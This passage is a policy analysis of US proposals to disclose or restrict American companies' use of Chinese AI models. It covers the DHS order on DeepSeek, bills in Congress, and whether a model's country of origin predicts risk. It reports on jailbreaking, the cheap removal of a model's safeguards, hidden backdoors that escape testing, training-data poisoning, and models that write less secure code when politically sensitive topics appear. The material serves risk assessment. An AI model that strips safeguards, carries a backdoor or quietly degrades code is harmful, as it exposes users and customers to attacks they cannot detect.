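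Reuters could not establish whether the idea was gaining support or would go through formal rulemaking. The White House and the Treasury did not respond to its questions. As of that report, officials had only discussed the proposal, and no company was required to post anything.

The administration wanted to discourage companies from relying on Chinese models without imposing restrictions that might anger industry or Beijing. Reuters described this as a "name and shame" campaign. Most European disclosure rules, by contrast, exist to inform regulators, customers or copyright owners. A company that expects to be shamed has less reason to look closely at its suppliers, because it can honestly disclose nothing if it does not know which base model they used. To prevent this, officials would have to require companies to ask their suppliers.

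They would also have to decide how far down the supply chain the duty goes. Suppose an American bank's programmers use Cursor. The bank, Anysphere or both might have to disclose Kimi. If only Anysphere had the duty, the bank's customers would not learn about the model from the bank's website. If both had it, thousands of companies might have to post a notice about one coding tool, and readers would soon ignore the notices.

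Thomson Reuters, which owns Reuters, told its own reporters that it uses a version of Alibaba's Qwen that it has "substantially retrained" and runs entirely on its own infrastructure. A strict disclosure rule would cover this model because of its starting weights. Under a rule with a threshold like the EU's, the model might no longer count as Alibaba's after enough retraining, although it could still have inherited flaws from the original.

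Reuters reported in September that a federal website used an Alibaba model to help people search proposed regulations. A disclosure duty that applied only to companies would not have covered this use by the government.

### Federal purchasing rules and bills in Congress

A binding order from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) already requires federal civilian agencies to stop buying products from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and to remove those they have. According to Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), the order is dated 24 July 2026, but the public notice appeared on 20 October. Agencies can request an exception within 60 days of the order. If that period began on 24 July, it ended on 22 September, four weeks before the public notice.

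The order does not apply to national security systems. It also does not stop private companies or individuals from using DeepSeek (The Korea Times, *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies*, 2026).

The order also covers "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations", which is the important part for suppliers. DHS issued it under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. According to *FASCSA Enforcement Begins*, the law firm PilieroMazza's advice to federal contractors, a standard contract clause bars contractors from supplying or using anything that an applicable order under that act prohibits. The clause also requires them to check the government's contracting website for new orders during a contract.

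If Pellmore wanted to sell its assistant to a federal agency, it would have to find out whether Tarnwell had built Tarn-8B on a DeepSeek model. The order would plainly apply if Tarnwell had copied DeepSeek's weights. If Tarnwell had instead trained new weights on DeepSeek's answers, a lawyer could argue either way about whether it had "used" a DeepSeek implementation. Pellmore would need a full account of Tarn-8B's lineage before it could argue the point.

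Congress is considering broader rules, including one that would apply to models from any country:

| Measure | Who would have to act | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Federal civilian agencies and their suppliers | DeepSeek's products and products built on them | Issued in July 2026 |
| Website notice | American companies | Their use of Chinese models | Under discussion in November 2026 |
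| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | All AI models from foreign adversaries | Not passed as of October 2026 |
| AI Foundation Model Transparency Act | Large model developers and some companies that build on their models | Training data, documentation, testing and links to base models | Sent to a House committee in March 2026 |

Moolenaar proposed the No Adversarial AI Act. In the House Select Committee on China's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026), he said it would build on the DeepSeek order by extending the ban to every foreign adversary's models. Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). Publicising risks is less restrictive than a ban because companies could still use the models.

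The AI Foundation Model Transparency Act (H.R. 8094) makes no distinction by nationality. LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094* explains that a company building on another model would have to link to that model's disclosure, and make its own if it had significantly changed, retrained or adapted the model. The main duties would apply to developers with more than 10 million monthly users or downloads, or training runs above 10²⁶ operations.

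The computing threshold is 1,000 times the rough figure at which the EU starts treating a model as general-purpose, though a popular model could qualify with much less computing. Fully open-source models would be exempt, and the bill would add no new penalties, according to ConductAtlas. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs (2026), the bill's sponsor, Don Beyer, gave reasons unrelated to China. He said the bill would help people decide whether to trust a model, and warned about biased decisions on housing, loans and medical care.

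### The argument over discouraging Chinese models

The chairmen's strongest claim is that China releases open-weight models partly to make other countries dependent on them. They cite a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI system with "international influence" and state support for loss-making developers. They add that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its best models. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Smalley that companies will "ignore security and safety issues" to save money.

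The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Two Loops* (2026) describes how cheap open models give China another advantage by speeding up the use of AI in its factories, logistics and robotics. China would get that benefit even if no American company downloaded the models, so disclosure in the United States would not affect it.

The administration has criticised Chinese developers more than it has restricted them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in July that the administration could sanction developers it found guilty of stealing intellectual property through distillation. In September, three American security agencies accused DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies of extracting billions of tokens from American models. But Reuters reported that officials had not punished any of the companies.

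Airbnb replied that its AI work "runs overwhelmingly on US-origin models" and that the few Chinese models it uses run only through approved American providers, which keep data and operations separate. It did not say whether "overwhelmingly" referred to requests, spending or computing power. The committees' figures show that the Chinese models did substantial work, but the figures do not contradict Airbnb's account of where the data goes.

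The Chinese embassy told Reuters that Beijing opposes turning trade and technology into political issues, which would "only stifle global AI advances and serve no one's interests". The embassy also said that China would protect its businesses' lawful rights. Its statement is a reasonable objection to treating every Chinese company as an arm of the state, but it doesn't address the security tests.

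Advocates of open models mostly want better American ones instead of rules that drive companies away from open weights. Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, notes that most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese and argues that the United States will leave the field to China unless it makes safer ones a national priority. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* agrees that Chinese laboratories are now the global default and proposes a legal "safe harbor" for open weights. The chairmen partly agree, since their first group of recommendations is about building an American alternative.

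Warning companies away from Chinese models without offering an alternative would push some of them back to expensive closed models and do little about copies that people already have. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) points out that developers lose control once they publish the weights, so a government can enforce restrictions only at certain points. Federal contracts and large companies' websites are two places where American officials can still reach the people who use a model.

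In *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, Remler (2026) argues that the government should gather evidence about Chinese models so that agencies and companies can manage the risks, while acting directly against China's AI developers. He rejects both a general ban on the models and doing nothing. The value of his approach depends on how well tests can identify which Chinese models are dangerous.

### Whether country of origin predicts security risk

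Much of the official evidence comes from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of NIST that evaluates AI models. In its first comprehensive comparison, CAISI tested DeepSeek's models against leading American ones, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss. According to a news report carried by MEXC, DeepSeek's models scored lower on almost all 19 benchmarks and were easier to jailbreak, or trick into ignoring their safety rules.

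The jailbreaking result matters more here than the low scores on tests of ability, which are not security flaws. Part of the gap might reflect budget or release method rather than nationality, because Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 are closed models from wealthy companies, while DeepSeek's models have open weights. The comparison with gpt-oss, an American open-weight model, is fairer. All of these models are also older, and a newer Chinese one might do better or worse.

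CAISI has since tested other Chinese models. In an article that the think tank CNAS (2026) also published, Remler counts five reports on Chinese models since January 2025 and describes the models' safeguards as consistently weak. Five reports with similar findings are much better evidence than one, but they cover few developers. A fair test of whether a model's nationality matters would run the same attacks on several open-weight models from each country.

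CAISI's reports also found that the models closely followed the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In their April letter to Anysphere, the chairmen cited federal testing in which leading Chinese models repeated approved narratives far more often than comparable American systems. Here a model's origin clearly affects its behaviour, because Chinese developers work under Chinese censorship. How much this matters depends on what the model is used for. A news company that uses Qwen to summarise articles has more reason to worry than a retailer that uses it to answer questions about washing machines.

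The committees cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive subjects. An ordinary coding test would not reveal this, because few testers mention politics in a programming task. A company could check a model by giving it the same tasks with and without sensitive words, repeating each one many times, and counting the security flaws in the code.

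This does not show that anyone meant to sabotage the code, because training a model to avoid certain subjects could also make it behave oddly when they come up. But insecure code is a problem for customers either way, and an American company that fine-tuned such a model could pass the flaw on. The result is therefore directly relevant to coding tools like Cursor, although it applies only to some Chinese models and is not evidence about Kimi in particular.

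Other evidence in the House report is really about open weights. In September, an American developer reported that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyber exploits by itself, at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview. Anthropic had held back that American model five months earlier as too dangerous for general release, but anyone could download Zhipu's.

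For an estimated $4,400, testers reduced the rate at which Zhipu's model refused harmful requests from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. This is alarming, but people can often remove the safeguards from American open-weight models too. The result also concerns what criminals can do with private copies, and they would not disclose that use.

The chairmen's example from South Korea has the same limitation. Several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of one another in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Disclosing which models the banks themselves used would not have stopped the breaches.

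A deliberate backdoor is the hardest risk to measure. War on the Rocks warns that a model with one can still pass leading safety tests. An attacker who knew the backdoor's trigger could use it at any time, but if the trigger appeared in, for example, one of every 10 million ordinary prompts, a tester who tried 100,000 of them would have about a 1% chance of finding it.

None of the test results above shows that a Chinese developer has planted a backdoor, but tests like these would probably miss a well-designed one. A model's origin may therefore still be a useful clue about motive and legal pressure, because the Chinese authorities have extensive powers over companies in China. But a non-Chinese origin doesn't show that a model is free of backdoors. Souly and colleagues showed that an attacker needs to poison only a few hundred documents, and an outsider could do that to an American developer's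 training data.

War on the Rocks supports its warning with Protect AI's count of suspicious files on Hugging Face, but that count covers models from every country.

A model's country of origin is a good predictor of political bias. It plausibly predicts weak safeguards too, though this is less certain, and whether it predicts backdoors is untested. Origin can help a buyer decide which tests to run, but it is a poor substitute for testing.

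### Which risks remain when a company runs the model itself

Separating the risks of a Chinese company's online service from the risks of its model weights makes it easier to judge Airbnb's defence and the DHS order.

| Risk | Through the Chinese company's own app or API | Through a copy on American servers |
|---|---|---|
| The developer or the Chinese state reads the prompts | Yes | Not through the weights alone, but other software could send data out |
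| The developer changes or withdraws the model | Yes | Not the existing copy, though later versions may be unavailable or have stricter licences |
| The model file contains malicious code | The customer never opens the file | Yes, but safe formats, scanning and isolation reduce the risk |
| The weights contain a backdoor | Yes | Yes |
| People can jailbreak the model | Yes | Yes, though the company can add its own filters |
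| Answers are politically biased, or code is less secure | Yes | Yes, unless further training removes the problem |

Airbnb's arrangement with American providers therefore deals well with the first two risks but does not address the last three. As Moolenaar told Reuters, some risks remain even if companies use their own infrastructure. Thomson Reuters went further by retraining its model. Retraining can improve accuracy and neutrality, but it may leave in place a backdoor that the company could not easily detect.

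Most of the reasons DHS gave for its order concern DeepSeek's own services. It pointed out that the company's servers are in China, that creating an account involves personal information, that prompts could carry sensitive data to China, and that researchers had found critical vulnerabilities in the iPhone app. None of these reasons applies to a separate product that runs DeepSeek's weights on an American server.

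DHS gave one reason that does apply to products built on the weights, which is that the models "may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". This is equally true of other downloaded models. The agency had a strong case for banning the app and a weaker one for banning everything built on the weights. It might reply that agencies cannot inspect each product and that a simple ban is safer. That is a fair argument for government systems with plenty of alternatives, but it would be less convincing for a small company choosing a model to sort its support tickets.

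### A nationality label or the full lineage

A label such as "uses a Chinese model" is short and easy for customers to understand, and an agency can use it to apply a ban. But somebody has to decide which country a model belongs to, and that can be difficult when companies build on one another's work.

Composer 2 would count as American if labels were based on the last developer's headquarters, with no mention of Kimi, but as Chinese if they were based on the original weights, however much Anysphere had changed the model. Many other models present the same problem, since developers have made more than 100,000 from Qwen alone, according to a research paper described by longform.social.

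Distillation makes the label even less meaningful. In written testimony to Moolenaar's committee, Mahmood (2026) cites the committee's earlier conclusion that DeepSeek very likely trained its R1 model on answers from OpenAI's models. R1's base model, V3, often identifies itself as ChatGPT. The weights are Chinese, but some of the training data may have come from an American model. The label would be accurate but would omit the part of the model's history that the chairmen complain about most.

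The full lineage would give the name and version of each earlier model, along with what each company took from it and then changed. Readers could use it to look up whether any of the developers were Chinese, but they could not identify a model from the label "Contains Chinese AI." If researchers found a flaw in one version of Kimi, a company would need to know that its coding tool was built on that version. The label would also describe tools built on Qwen or DeepSeek, which might not have the flaw.

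Anyone who discloses a model's lineage should also disclose where the model runs, because that determines who can read the prompts. Pellmore's notice could be short: "Our assistant is fine-tuned from Tarn-8B, made by Tarnwell. We run it on our own servers. Another company translates messages." Pellmore would also have to name the translation company and ask it what its model was based on.

Such a notice would tell attackers which public model to practise on, as the NCSC warned in 2022, and it could embarrass a company that had presented borrowed work as its own. Embarrassment is a weak reason for secrecy. The security risk is more serious, but secrecy is not reliable protection, since an outside developer worked out what Composer 2 was built on without Anysphere's help.
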